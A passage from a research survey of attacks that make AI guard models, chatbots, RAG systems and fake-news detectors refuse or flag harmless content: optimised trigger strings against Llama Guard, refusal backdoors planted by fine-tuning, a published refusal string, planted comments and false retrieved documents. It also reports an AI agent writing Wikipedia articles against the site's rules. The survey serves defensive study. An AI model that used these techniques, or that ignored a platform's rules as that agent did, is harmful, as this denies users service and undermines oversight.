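Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, used this idea to attack guard models. They wanted the guard to block harmless requests so that a user could no longer get answers from the AI model behind it, whereas a jailbreak gets a harmful request past the guard.

In their scenario, the user's software wraps each message in a template before sending it to the server, and the attacker has altered the template. Let f be the guard, which returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Let t be the normal template and t′ the altered one. The attack succeeds completely if

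f(m + t) = 0 and f(m + t′) = 1 for every m in M,

where M is a set of harmless messages. The attacker doesn't know what the user will type, so the added text has to work on arithmetic problems, programming tasks and general questions alike.

The paper covers white-box and black-box attackers who can insert text into a user's requests. An attacker with access to a model's fine-tuning can instead train it to refuse harmless requests, either always or only when a request contains a chosen sentence.

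For attacks that insert text, the search starts with a plainly harmful request. At each step, the program replaces or deletes parts of the request and discards versions that no longer cause enough test messages to be flagged. Among the remaining versions, it favours those that are short and no longer resemble the original in meaning. In a published run of 50 steps, the search reduced a request about a bomb to a few fragments that make no sense together. It removed all the original violent words but added a new one.

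Anyone who can add text to a message can get it blocked by adding an openly harmful request, but flagging the result would then be correct. The researchers use a search to make the added text hard to notice. An existing optimisation method without their changes produced strings that averaged 179 characters, and their method reduced the average to 40.

They tested the strings on three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's downloadable guard model, with harmless prompts they had not used in the search. The table shows the share of those prompts that the guard flagged, averaged over 20 runs.

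| Position of the added text, and words allowed | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End, anything allowed | 96.3% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| End, English words only | 93.1% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| End, English words but no listed toxic words | 81.3% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Start, anything allowed | 68.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Random position, anything allowed | 53.5% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
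| Random position, no listed toxic words | 39.3% | 64.8% | 81.8% |

The strings for Llama Guard 3 were about 40 characters long when the search could use any vocabulary, and about 30 when it was limited to English words. The published examples of the English-only strings still contain word fragments and are not readable sentences. Banning a list of toxic words lengthened the strings to 49 characters but did not make them less effective. Llama Guard 3 was therefore not reacting only to the listed words, although related words or fragments missing from the list may still have contributed.

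The added text worked best on short messages. General questions in the test mostly had fewer than 300 characters, while many logic and programming problems had more than 1,000. A long message has much more harmless text to outweigh the added string.

The attack became more effective with each generation of Llama Guard, especially in the harder settings in the lower half of the table. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have paid too little attention to false positives. Another possible reason is that newer versions are better at recognising fragments of harmful language, which the attack strings can contain. The experiments can't separate these explanations, but if the second is right, some of the weakness is a side effect of better detection.

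### Without the guard's parameters

Companies rarely publish the parameters of their commercial models, so an attacker usually has to work without them. The black-box search, which tried random substitutions, deletions and swaps, still got Llama Guard 3 to flag 85.1 per cent of harmless prompts when the text came at the end, and 51.3 per cent when it came at a random position. The strings averaged only 12 characters. However, the search drew its replacement words from a list of those that had come up often in the white-box search, and a real attacker might not have such a list.

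For OpenAI's chat models, the researchers counted a refusal as a successful attack. Text added to the end of the message made GPT-3.5 refuse 52.7 per cent of harmless prompts, but GPT-4o refused only 15.5 per cent. They report a similarly low rate for Google's Gemini.

An attacker can also optimise a string on a guard model that anyone can download, then use it against another system. When strings made for Llama Guard 3 were added to harmless prompts, Llama Guard 2 flagged 65.8 per cent of them and the original Llama Guard flagged 27.8 per cent. Vicuna, an open chat model, flagged 54.8 per cent, and GPT-4o flagged 0.7 per cent. Llama Guard 2 and 3 both derive from versions of Llama 3, so the high rate for Llama Guard 2 fits what Wallace and colleagues found in models trained on the same data. A company that uses a slightly modified public guard model may be much more exposed to this attack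 than one that has built its own.

The fine-tuning attacks needed very little data. Ten examples of a harmless request followed by a refusal, submitted through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4 per cent of harmless prompts. With 20 examples, the researchers trained it to refuse when the request contained a polite, ordinary sentence and to answer normally otherwise. When that sentence was present, it refused 77.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was again more resistant, with 2.3 per cent and 12.5 per cent. These attacks affect only the customised copy of the model that the attacker fine-tunes, so the victims would be the users of that copy. (Planted training examples can do wider damage, which is the subject of a later section.)

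### Does reasoning protect a model?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attacks because it reasons through problems in steps, which they think makes a model less affected by nonsensical text. But GPT-4o is not normally classed as a reasoning model. People usually keep that term for models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and GPT-4o answers directly. GPT-3.5 also answers directly, yet attacks that added text to the end of a message succeeded against it more than three times as often as against GPT-4o. Something else must explain the difference, such as GPT-4o's greater general ability or a change in how OpenAI trained its models to refuse.

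The comparison with Llama Guard is also flawed because the models had different tasks. Llama Guard only labels messages safe or unsafe, and a suspicious fragment is a reason to choose "unsafe". A chat model can ignore gibberish added to a maths question and answer the question. GPT-4o might do much worse if asked to judge the same message against a safety policy.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of the hypothesis in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. They made small changes to harmless pictures so that guard models would reject any request that included them. They had white-box access to four guards, one of which, ShieldVLM, reasons about the picture and text together before giving a verdict. ShieldVLM rejected almost no ordinary requests with the original pictures, but between 70 and 77 per cent with the altered ones. The other three guards rejected 74 to 86 per cent with the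 altered pictures.

Reasoning therefore gave at most modest protection here, and ShieldVLM also differs from the other guards in its training data. The result may not carry over fully to text, because an attacker has to replace whole words instead of slightly adjusting every pixel, which makes the search harder and the change easier to see.

The altered pictures made for one guard fooled the others only 0.7 to 3.7 per cent of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences in how the guards turn pictures into numbers. They point out that this could suit a company attacking a competitor, since the attacker's own guard would keep working.

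Reasoning can also create a weakness. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied guards that check each action of an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser. They wrote text that resembled the guard's own checklist, but with more risks to assess and more steps to complete, and put it where the agent would read it. The guards then produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. More capable guards could get stuck for longer because they followed the extra steps more closely.

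The guard gives no wrong verdict here, so this is not a false-positive attack, but it can have the same effect. If an operator limits the length of the analysis and the system blocks any action whose analysis reaches the limit, harmless actions can get blocked. Allowing those actions instead would let an attacker get a harmful one through by prolonging the analysis.

The readable text that Zhou and colleagues optimised on a single open guard worked on eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Zhang's meaningless strings barely affected GPT-4o. The two attacks have different aims, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that meaningless strings depend on the peculiarities of one model, while readable text can exploit something many models are designed to do.

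### Defences and newer guards

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that other researchers had developed against jailbreaks. One makes random changes to the message to try to break the attacker's string. The other adds protective text that a search has optimised to counteract the string.

Both defences made the attack less successful but also made the guard far less accurate. On ordinary prompts, with no attack under way, it caught fewer than 30 per cent of harmful requests (the true positive rate, or recall) and blocked more than 10 per cent of harmless ones (the false positive rate). The researchers also advise users to protect their software and, if many of their requests suddenly fail, to check by hand what the software is sending.

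Tests suggest that a few suspicious words are usually not enough to make a guard model flag a harmless prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model reads. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the prompts with one or two such words and 0.88 per cent of those with three. Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.65 per cent of the prompts with three. Granite was more sensitive, flagging 1.77 per cent of prompts with one word and 10.62 per cent of those with three.

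A program-optimised string is far more effective than a handful of suspicious words, at least against Llama Guard 3. The difference may look larger than it is because Zhang's strings started as requests about subjects such as bombs or assault, whereas words typical of prompt injection don't suggest those subjects.

Longer additions cause more false positives. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared guards on plain requests and on requests augmented with other text. Llama Guard 4's false positive rate rose from 7 per cent on the plain requests to 24 per cent on the augmented ones, and Llama Guard 3's rose from 2 to 8 per cent. YuFeng-XGuard, which is about the same size as Llama Guard 3, stayed at 3 per cent, so the problem is avoidable. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 in both of these tests, which continues the trend from the earlier versions, although neither test repeats Zhang's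 attack.

### Getting text into someone else's request

The high success rates apply only if the attacker has already put text into another person's request, which may be the hardest part. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to do this. An attacker could exploit a flaw in the user's software, publish an appealing prompt template that contains the string, or control a file that an AI agent adds to its requests. An employee or a supplier could also tamper with the fine-tuning.

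One case study examined AnythingLLM, a program for building AI applications that keeps its templates in editable settings. The public register of software flaws listed 46 for the program, most of which allowed improper access to files. Adding one of the strings to the template made Llama Guard 3 block almost every request.

This shows that the attack would work after a break-in, but someone who can write to a user's files has many other ways to cause harm. Blocking the user's requests is attractive mainly because it is discreet, since the user sees only refusals and may blame the AI company. But the researchers acknowledge that anyone who looks in the settings file can find and delete the string. The shared template seems more plausible because it needs no break-in. People copy templates from websites, and few would question a short odd fragment in a long one.

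An attacker who controls the text a model reads can easily insert a passage into it. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a version of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through JavaScript packages. Many security teams ask a language model whether a package is dangerous. The attacker began the infected file with a passage that looked like a forbidden request about weapons so that the model would refuse to continue.

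Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis however he supplied the file. Gemini's guardrail blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen processed the whole file and identified the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code correctly before the separate guardrail stopped it, so better reasoning in the main model would not have helped.

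The security team's request was legitimate, which makes the refusal a false positive. If the scanning software then treats "no answer" as "nothing found", it misses the malware. Tom's Hardware reported the same trick in a campaign called Hades. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, notes that conventional detection rules still work on such files, so the trick mainly threatens systems that rely on a language model alone.

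### A published test string

For a time, anyone could make Claude refuse by using a string that Anthropic had published. An older version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers the string so they could test how their software handled a refusal. It also warned that refusals would continue until the developer removed the refused turn from the conversation. The string worked as a universal trigger, but it did what Anthropic intended and so exposed no classifier error.

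People soon used it for other purposes. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a blog in response to a flood of AI-generated spam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 paused the chat when asked about a page that contained it.

In March 2026 a Wikipedia editor used the string against TomWikiAssist, an AI agent built on Claude that had been writing articles in breach of the site's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls the string a known countermeasure. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), published under the agent's own name, reports that the agent's scheduled sessions stopped whenever they fetched the talk page with the string, and that finding the cause took twelve hours, but Gizmodo reported that the string didn't work. The agent's account is more specific about the logs and the eventual repair, but it is an AI system's description of its own failure.

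Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists other places where someone could plant the string, including support tickets, program logs and shared chats. One copy in a stored conversation could block every later request. A customer could also put it in their own messages to stop an automated compliance check. Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026.

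The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer includes it and recommends retrying refused requests on another Claude model. The document also warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors won't detect one.

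## Comments and retrieved documents that change the verdict

Many of the fake-news detectors researchers have built read an article's comments together with the article. Anyone with an account can comment on a public news article, so a stranger can change the verdict on an article they cannot edit. By contrast, an attacker usually needs a break-in or a trick to get text into somebody else's private request.

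Comments are worth reading because they can contain information the article lacks. A false report can be written as soberly as a true one, but its readers may include a witness or someone who has already seen the story debunked. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) describes comments as a strong predictor of fake news and then shows how to abuse them. It notes that people expect slang and mistakes in comments, so an odd one attracts little attention.

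### How one comment changes the score

The simplest detector in Le's tests turns each comment into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and joins the average to another list that represents the article. An invented example with single numbers shows what this means for an attacker. Suppose that

z = article + average of the comments,

and that a true article contributes −1, each ordinary comment −0.5 and a hostile comment 4. If the hostile comment is the only one, z is 3 and the score is 0.95, so the detector flags the article. If nine ordinary comments are already there, z is −1.05 and the score is 0.26. The attacker would then need five hostile comments, since they must make up more than a third of the total.

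An article is therefore most exposed just after publication. Some other detectors process comments in order with a recurrent network, which updates a running summary after each one. The detector dEFEND learns which comments matter most for which sentences of the article, so a single comment may get far more than an equal share of the weight.

### A program that writes the comments

MALCOM is a neural network that writes a comment one word at a time, based on the article, the words so far and a random input that lets it produce several comments for the same article. Its training minimises the sum of four terms:

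imitation + realism + topic + attack.

The imitation term falls as the network gets better at predicting real comments. The realism term comes from a rival network that learns to tell real comments from generated ones, and it falls when the generator fools the rival. The topic term measures how far the generated comments as a group differ from the articles' headlines. If the attacker wants the label "fake", the attack term is the average of

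−log f(x, C + c),

where f is the detector's probability of "fake" for article x with its existing comments C and the new comment c. Wallace and colleagues minimised the same kind of quantity to find their universal triggers, but MALCOM writes a new comment for each article.

Le and colleagues used two datasets, GossipCop, with 4,792 celebrity stories, and PHEME, with 5,476 rumours and other posts about breaking news. They trained on nine tenths of each and tested on the rest. In the white-box setting, adding MALCOM's comments caused the detector to label as fake about 92 per cent of the true GossipCop stories and 95 per cent of the true PHEME posts that it had previously classified correctly. In one example, a detector changed its verdict on a Guardian article after the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago" was added. The comment doesn't dispute anything, so readers and moderators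 would have no obvious reason to remove it.

The paper's abstract attributes the 93.5 per cent to five detectors, but its white-box experiments used only the recurrent network. The paper also reports that black-box attacks on five detectors succeeded 90 per cent of the time, but those attacks got false stories labelled real. The 90 per cent rate therefore doesn't show how often an outsider without the parameters could get true news flagged.

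The detectors were also weak. Their accuracy ranged from 61 to 78 per cent, while always answering "real" would have been right about 60 per cent of the time on GossipCop and 64 per cent on PHEME. One detector did slightly worse than that on PHEME. When the researchers removed the attack term from MALCOM's training, so that it wrote ordinary comments, those comments still changed the verdict to "real" for 43 per cent of correctly flagged GossipCop stories. Much of the attack's success therefore came from how easily any comment could sway a detector when the article had no others.

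Existing comments gave only limited protection. Among GossipCop stories with up to 20 comments, the white-box attack still made at least 80 per cent of the false ones pass as real when the attacker added two comments for every five already there.

It is also hard to remove hostile comments without removing honest ones. Le and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise MALCOM's comments by their language, and it was right 68 per cent of the time. They estimate that it would delete about 70 per cent of the generated comments along with 30 per cent of the human ones. In another test, a spelling filter removed about a third of the real comments. People identified machine-written comments correctly 61 per cent of the time. This was not significantly better than guessing, but the test had only 46 responses, too few to rule out a modest ability to spot them.

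### Genuine comments from other articles

An attacker can avoid such filters by using comments that people really wrote. Koren, Underwood and colleagues tried this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They measured the influence of each comment in a dataset as

influence = P(fake, with this comment alone) − P(fake, with no comments),

where both probabilities refer to the article on which the comment originally appeared. To get a true article flagged, they picked comments from false articles that had raised the detector's suspicion there. They then added one of them to the true article.

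Some of the moved comments were on the same topic as the new article. Others were generic, with little connection even to the article they came from. The researchers tested both kinds on dEFEND and two general-purpose text classifiers. In nearly all cases, the attacks did at least as well as MALCOM and an older method that copies comments without measuring their influence. Choosing the comments with a substitute detector also worked, so the attacker does not have to query the real one. The conference summary gives no separate rate for true news misclassified as fake, but it reports that topical comments worked particularly well at getting fake news classified as true.

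The least accurate detector, at 69 per cent, was the easiest to fool. The other two were more than 80 per cent accurate, but dEFEND, which was designed to detect fake news, was harder to fool than the general-purpose RoBERTa. Accuracy on ordinary articles is therefore only a rough guide to how well a detector withstands hostile comments.

The success of generic comments suggests that the detectors had learned a shortcut from the comments' wording, much as toxicity classifiers learned one from words for groups of people. It also means that the detectors will react the same way when an ordinary reader, rather than an attacker, leaves the same sort of remark under a true story.

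Ahmed and Spezzano (2026), in *A New Attack Surface*, exploit the wording more directly. They use Shapley values, which Hartmann and colleagues used to trace false positives, to find the words that push a detector towards "fake" or "real", and then ask a language model to write a natural comment containing those words. They report higher success rates than earlier methods, including MALCOM and copied comments, against the three detectors that Koren and colleagues used.

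### Comments that argue against the article

These attacks all depend on what a particular detector has learned. A comment can also mislead by making a claim or an argument that the detector can't check. In *CogniDir* (2025, revised 2026), Tong, Gong and colleagues had language models write three types of misleading comment: distorted facts, confused logic and emotional manipulation. One set of comments responds to a true health bureau notice that reports no new cases of a respiratory illness and advises people to keep wearing masks in crowds. The distorted-facts comment claims a hospital reported 47 new cases. The confused-logic comment argues that if people still need masks when there are no cases, either the treatment fails or the data is fake. The emotional comment cites a friend at the hospital who says officials are hiding deaths.

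The models that wrote these comments received only the news item and an original comment, and had no access to any detector. The researchers then tested five neural-network detectors and four general language models on two collections of posts from the Chinese network Weibo and an English rumour collection. The table shows some results on the older Weibo collection, Weibo16. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for false and true items.

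| Detector | Original comments | Misleading comments | Misleading comments, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (language model) | 0.831 | 0.282 | 0.716 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.895 | 0.366 | 0.578 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
| dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| CogniDir's own detector | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |

Qwen's drop is the most striking result, but it depends partly on the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Language models normally use some randomness. When Tong and colleagues turned it off, Qwen's score fell from 0.805 to 0.495 and recovered to only 0.529 in the final column.

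F1 also doesn't show whether a detector wrongly flagged true items or missed false ones. The Weibo16 test set has 70 false items and 112 true ones. A detector that called everything false would score 0.278, and one that called everything true would score 0.381. Qwen's 0.282 could therefore mean that it flagged nearly every true item, but some mixes of both errors would give the same score.

Tong and colleagues reported GenFEND's verdict changes in each direction separately. With the misleading comments, it flagged 36.4 per cent of the true Weibo16 items that it had previously cleared. The rate was 39.0 per cent on the newer Weibo collection and 54.5 per cent on the English one. These are the most relevant figures for false positives, because the comments came from outside and the detector was already accurate on the Weibo posts. They are well below MALCOM's 93.5 per cent, as expected, since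 nobody optimised the comments against the detector. The English figure is uncertain because that test set has only 39 true items, so each one changes the rate by at least 2.6 percentage points.

The paper's measure of attack success also needs a correction. It is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong, in either direction, so it should be zero when nobody adds a comment. But for CogniDir's own detector before retraining, the reported value is 0.145 with no added comments and 0.287 with three misleading ones. The 0.145 presumably consists of ordinary errors, so the comments account for only about half of the 0.287.

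The detector errs by giving an anonymous, unsupported claim enough weight to overturn a correct verdict. It isn't obvious that it should ignore such comments altogether. If a hospital really had reported 47 cases, the comment would be useful information, and a person who couldn't check the claim might also begin to doubt the notice.

### Retraining on misleading comments

CogniDir is also a training method that concentrates on whichever type of comment the detector handles worst. After each round, the program measures the detector's accuracy a on each type, and the typical probability q that it gives to the correct answer. It combines them into a vulnerability score,

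s = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q),

and gives each type a share of the next round's comments equal to its s + 1 divided by the total of s + 1 for all three types. During training, accuracy on emotional comments rose from 0.59 to 0.82. The gap between the easiest and hardest types shrank from 0.23 to 0.08.

The adjustment itself may have contributed little to this. The initial accuracies were 0.82, 0.69 and 0.59. If the detector's confidence matched these accuracies (q = a), the formula would give shares of 31, 34 and 35 per cent. With six comments per article, that rounds to two of each type, the same as without the formula. Yet Tong and colleagues found that replacing the vulnerability scores with random ones lowered F1 by about 16 points on average, which is hard to explain unless the detector's confidence differed greatly from its accuracy.

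Some of the recovery may also come from a new shortcut. When the researchers used only Qwen's comments for training and testing, the retrained detector scored 0.924 on the English collection, compared with 0.822 on the original comments. This was anomalous because an attack should not make the task easier. Tong and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to recognise Qwen's style, so they mixed comments from three language models in the main experiments, which removed the anomaly on the English collection.

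If misleading comments always point towards the wrong answer, a detector that recognises them could reverse them to get the right one. It might then treat a sincere reader's doubts about a false story as a sign that the story is true. The test comments came from the same three language models as the training comments, so the results give little indication of how well the method would work on comments from human trolls or a different model.

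### When an AI model looks up documents

Retrieved documents, like comments, can let strangers influence a verdict. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI model receives documents before it answers a question. The software converts the question and every document in a collection into lists of numbers, ranks the documents by their similarity to the question, and puts the top few into the prompt. This gives the model more recent information and makes it less likely to invent facts. But if the collection includes a wiki or a forum, outsiders can write some of what the model reads.

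A false positive here is usually a refusal to answer a harmless question. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) measured how often harmful text in the retrieved passages causes such refusals. Their RagRefuse dataset combines harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, in 15 arrangements. In one example, a question about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain comes with two ordinary medical passages and one about a fake certificate for euthanasia.

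Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 per cent of the harmless questions in the test set. A single harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled its refusal rate, and increasing the number of passages from three to seven added another 20 to 25 per cent. The model refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law. Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7 per cent of the harmless questions. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen being a reasoning model, but Qwen1.5 is an ordinary chat model. Different safety training seems a more likely explanation.

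Some of Llama's refusals may have been reasonable. The prompt limited the models to the passages, and in some arrangements every passage was harmful. A model that declined to answer a chest-pain question from such material might have been following its instructions. The test set also contains far more harmful text than most real collections would, so 53.4 per cent is not an estimate of how often users meet this problem.

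Maskey and colleagues reduced refusals of harmless questions by editing each model's internal numbers as it wrote. They averaged these numbers over harmless questions the model had answered, did the same for those it had wrongly refused, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of this difference cut the refusal rate on harmless questions to 4.3 per cent for Llama and zero for Qwen. The researchers chose the strength of the edit using some of the test questions, which may exaggerate the improvement. Their main results cover only harmless questions, so it is unclear how many harmful ones the edited models would answer.

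### A false document that makes a subject look forbidden

Retrieved text can trigger a refusal without being harmful. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TabooRAG, an attack that plants one false document for each question it aims to block. The document makes an ordinary subject look restricted. For a question about somebody's identity, it might describe a court order that protects that person's privacy. It contains no instructions to the model and no strange strings of characters. The model refuses because, if the document were true, answering might break the model's rules.

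The attack works only if the software retrieves the document and the model then refuses, so

P(blocked) = P(retrieved) × P(refused, if retrieved).

Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each of three public collections: Natural Questions (NQ), MS-MARCO and HotpotQA. They developed the documents on a substitute system, then tested them on nine models without further adjustment. The table shows the share of questions blocked, out of those the model had answered before the attack.

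| Model | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.6% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.6% | 50.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8% | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1% | 46.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% | 56.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.3% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% | 65.0% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |

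The average is 66.2 per cent. GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 questions as far from any risk and the other 92 as harmless but close to a risk. Most of the 92 came from MS-MARCO, which contains many health searches.

Getting the document retrieved was harder than getting it to block the answer. For GPT-5.2, the software retrieved the document for 82.4 per cent of the NQ questions, 70.6 per cent of the MS-MARCO questions and all of the HotpotQA questions. Dividing the blocking rates by these figures shows that, once retrieved, the document blocked the answer between 93 and 97 per cent of the time.

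GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have the highest rates on NQ and HotpotQA, but both were also used to make the documents. GPT-5.2 wrote them, and the substitute system used DeepSeek-V3.2. The 94.5 per cent is also based on few questions. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.2 had answered only about 65 of the 200 HotpotQA questions before the attack.

The rates also include replies other than safety refusals. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if the documents held no answer, and Li and colleagues counted that reply as a successful block if the model had answered before. The user gets no answer either way, but a model may give that reply because the documents contradict each other rather than because it classified the subject as forbidden.

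### Why the same document works on many models

TabooRAG's documents transferred to other models much better than Zhang and colleagues' meaningless strings. Documents developed on the small Llama-3-8B model blocked GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3 per cent of NQ questions. Li and colleagues think this is because companies train their models to refuse similar things, such as requests that could cause injury or expose private information.

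The researchers tested this idea by checking whether the same documents worked on models from different families. For each model, they ranked the cases by how many models from other families had failed to answer. About 80 per cent of the time, a case the model failed to answer ranked above one it answered, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The pattern remained when they controlled for the vocabulary of the questions and documents.

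This is good evidence that the models share a weakness, but less clear evidence that it lies in their safety rules. All nine models read the same retrieved passages, so if the honest passages answered a question poorly, the false document would have had less competition in every model. Measurements inside five open models do support the researchers' explanation. TabooRAG's documents moved the models' internal numbers towards the pattern associated with refusing harmful requests more consistently than documents from older attacks did.

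Those older attacks mostly plant instructions, which newer models often ignore. One method, MutedRAG, blocked 74.8 per cent of NQ questions on Llama-3-8B but only 5.6 per cent on GPT-5.2. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved documents because the documents should not contain any, but they can't train it to ignore the facts, which are the reason for retrieving the documents.

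Filters that look for instructions have the same limitation. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects planted instructions, lowered TabooRAG's average success only from 66.2 to 62.1 per cent when it screened new documents. But WDoS, an attack that puts an instruction to refuse inside a safety warning, blocked 87.7 per cent of HotpotQA questions on GPT-5.2 without the filter and none with it.

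Other defences gave uneven results. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced TabooRAG's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 68.5 to 43.8 per cent on MS-MARCO, but barely changed it on the other two collections. Asking for a second check of each refusal helped little, because the false document also supplies a plausible reason for refusing.

An attacker still has to get a document into the collection and anticipate what people will ask. Li and colleagues gave the attack the exact questions and ran it only on their own test systems. Neither they nor Maskey and colleagues tested a fact-checking system, where a successful attack would produce a wrong verdict on a claim instead of a refusal.

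Screening documents with a fake-news classifier before they entered the collection was among the more useful defences. It cut TabooRAG's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 76.3 to 53.7 per cent on NQ and from 94.5 to 76.9 per cent on HotpotQA, but hardly changed it on MS-MARCO. The classifier's false positives would also keep legitimate documents out of the collection.

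## Rewording and writing style

Unlike a planted comment or document, a rewording adds no information that could change a classifier's verdict. If swapping in a synonym changes the verdict anyway, the classifier was responding to the text's wording and not only to its meaning.

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes a propaganda detector that changed its verdict on a plain sentence about how many homes a hurricane had destroyed in Puerto Rico when "homes" was replaced with "houses". The paper doesn't say whether the verdict changed from harmless to propaganda or the other way round. Only the first would be a false positive, but much of the research on rewording doesn't report the direction of the change.

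### How BODEGA scores an attack

The example comes from BODEGA, a benchmark that Przybyła and colleagues built to test attacks on credibility classifiers. It has four tasks, with about 400 test texts each.

| Task | What the classifier reads | What it should flag |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole news article | Articles from strongly partisan sources |
| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | Sentences that use a propaganda technique |
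| Rumours | A Twitter thread with its replies | Threads that start from an unreliable source |
| Fact-checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | Claims that the evidence refutes |

Only fact-checking assesses whether a statement is true. A partisan source can publish an accurate article, and a rumour can turn out to be true.

An attack gets a score for each text:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

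Confusion is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from a language model that estimates how close two texts are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text. Turning "homes" into "houses" takes two edits in a text of 199 characters, which gives a character similarity of 0.99. If the verdict changed and the semantic similarity were 0.95, the score would be 1 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94.

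The benchmark averages this score over all the test texts, so very different attacks can get the same result. An attack that changes half the verdicts with near-perfect synonyms scores about 0.47, as does one that changes every verdict but badly damages the text.

The researchers tested eight existing attack programs on four classifiers: a small recurrent network, BERT, and two sizes of Google's Gemma language model. The programs could submit unlimited versions of a text and received the classifier's numerical score for each. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces individual words, changed 90 per cent of the verdicts on hyperpartisan news, 83 per cent on fact-checking, 72 per cent on propaganda and 62 per cent on rumours. It needed an average of 910 tries per news article and 76 per propaganda sentence. Rumour verdicts may have been harder to change because a thread contains many posts, each with its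 own clues.

According to the paper's abstract, attacks on Gemma were up to 27 per cent more successful than attacks on BERT. This figure compares BODEGA scores, not how often the verdict changed, and comes from one task in one setting. The table gives the best attack's score in each case. "Any change" counts every changed verdict, while "evasion only" counts non-credible texts that the classifier first flagged and then passed.

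| Task | BERT, any change | Gemma 7B, any change | BERT, evasion only | Gemma 7B, evasion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Rumours | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Fact-checking | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The 27 per cent is the relative difference between 0.41 and 0.52 in the bottom row. On hyperpartisan news, Gemma's score was 46 per cent lower than BERT's in the same setting. Averaged over the four tasks, Gemma was slightly harder to fool than BERT in both settings. Larger models are therefore not reliably safer, but the results don't show that they are generally easier to fool. The small recurrent network was the easiest to fool throughout.

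### Which way the verdict changed

The 27 per cent figure also does not measure false positives, because the evasion-only setting excludes texts that should pass. BODEGA has no equivalent setting for harmless texts that become flagged.

The "any change" setting counts four outcomes as success. The classifier may flag a credible text it had accepted, which is a new false positive, or accept a non-credible text it had flagged. An attack can also raise its success rate by correcting the classifier's mistakes, either clearing a text that the classifier had wrongly flagged or getting it to flag one it had missed.

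A very high success rate still says something about credible texts. Suppose that a share p of the texts is non-credible and an attack changes a share s of all verdicts. Even if it changed the verdict on every non-credible text, the remaining changes must have affected credible ones, so at least

(s − p) / (1 − p)

of the credible texts changed. About 29 per cent of the propaganda sentences are non-credible, and the most successful program changed 84 per cent of the verdicts. That means at least 77 per cent of the propaganda-free sentences changed verdict. Most of these were probably new false positives, since the classifiers had presumably cleared most of the harmless sentences to begin with.

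On fact-checking, scores were higher in the setting that counted all changes, so it must have been easier to get a supported claim labelled "refuted" than the reverse. The opposite was true of rumours, where it was harder to get a credible thread flagged than to get a rumour passed.

The fact-checking result stems from the task itself, because a claim has to agree with the evidence in every detail and changing one detail is enough to contradict it. One attack changed the year of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* in a claim from 1986 to 1987, while the evidence still gave 1986. A classifier that switched from "supported" to "refuted" was correct. Yet this example had one of the 20 highest BODEGA scores in its group, because 1986 and 1987 look so similar.

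### With only fifty tries

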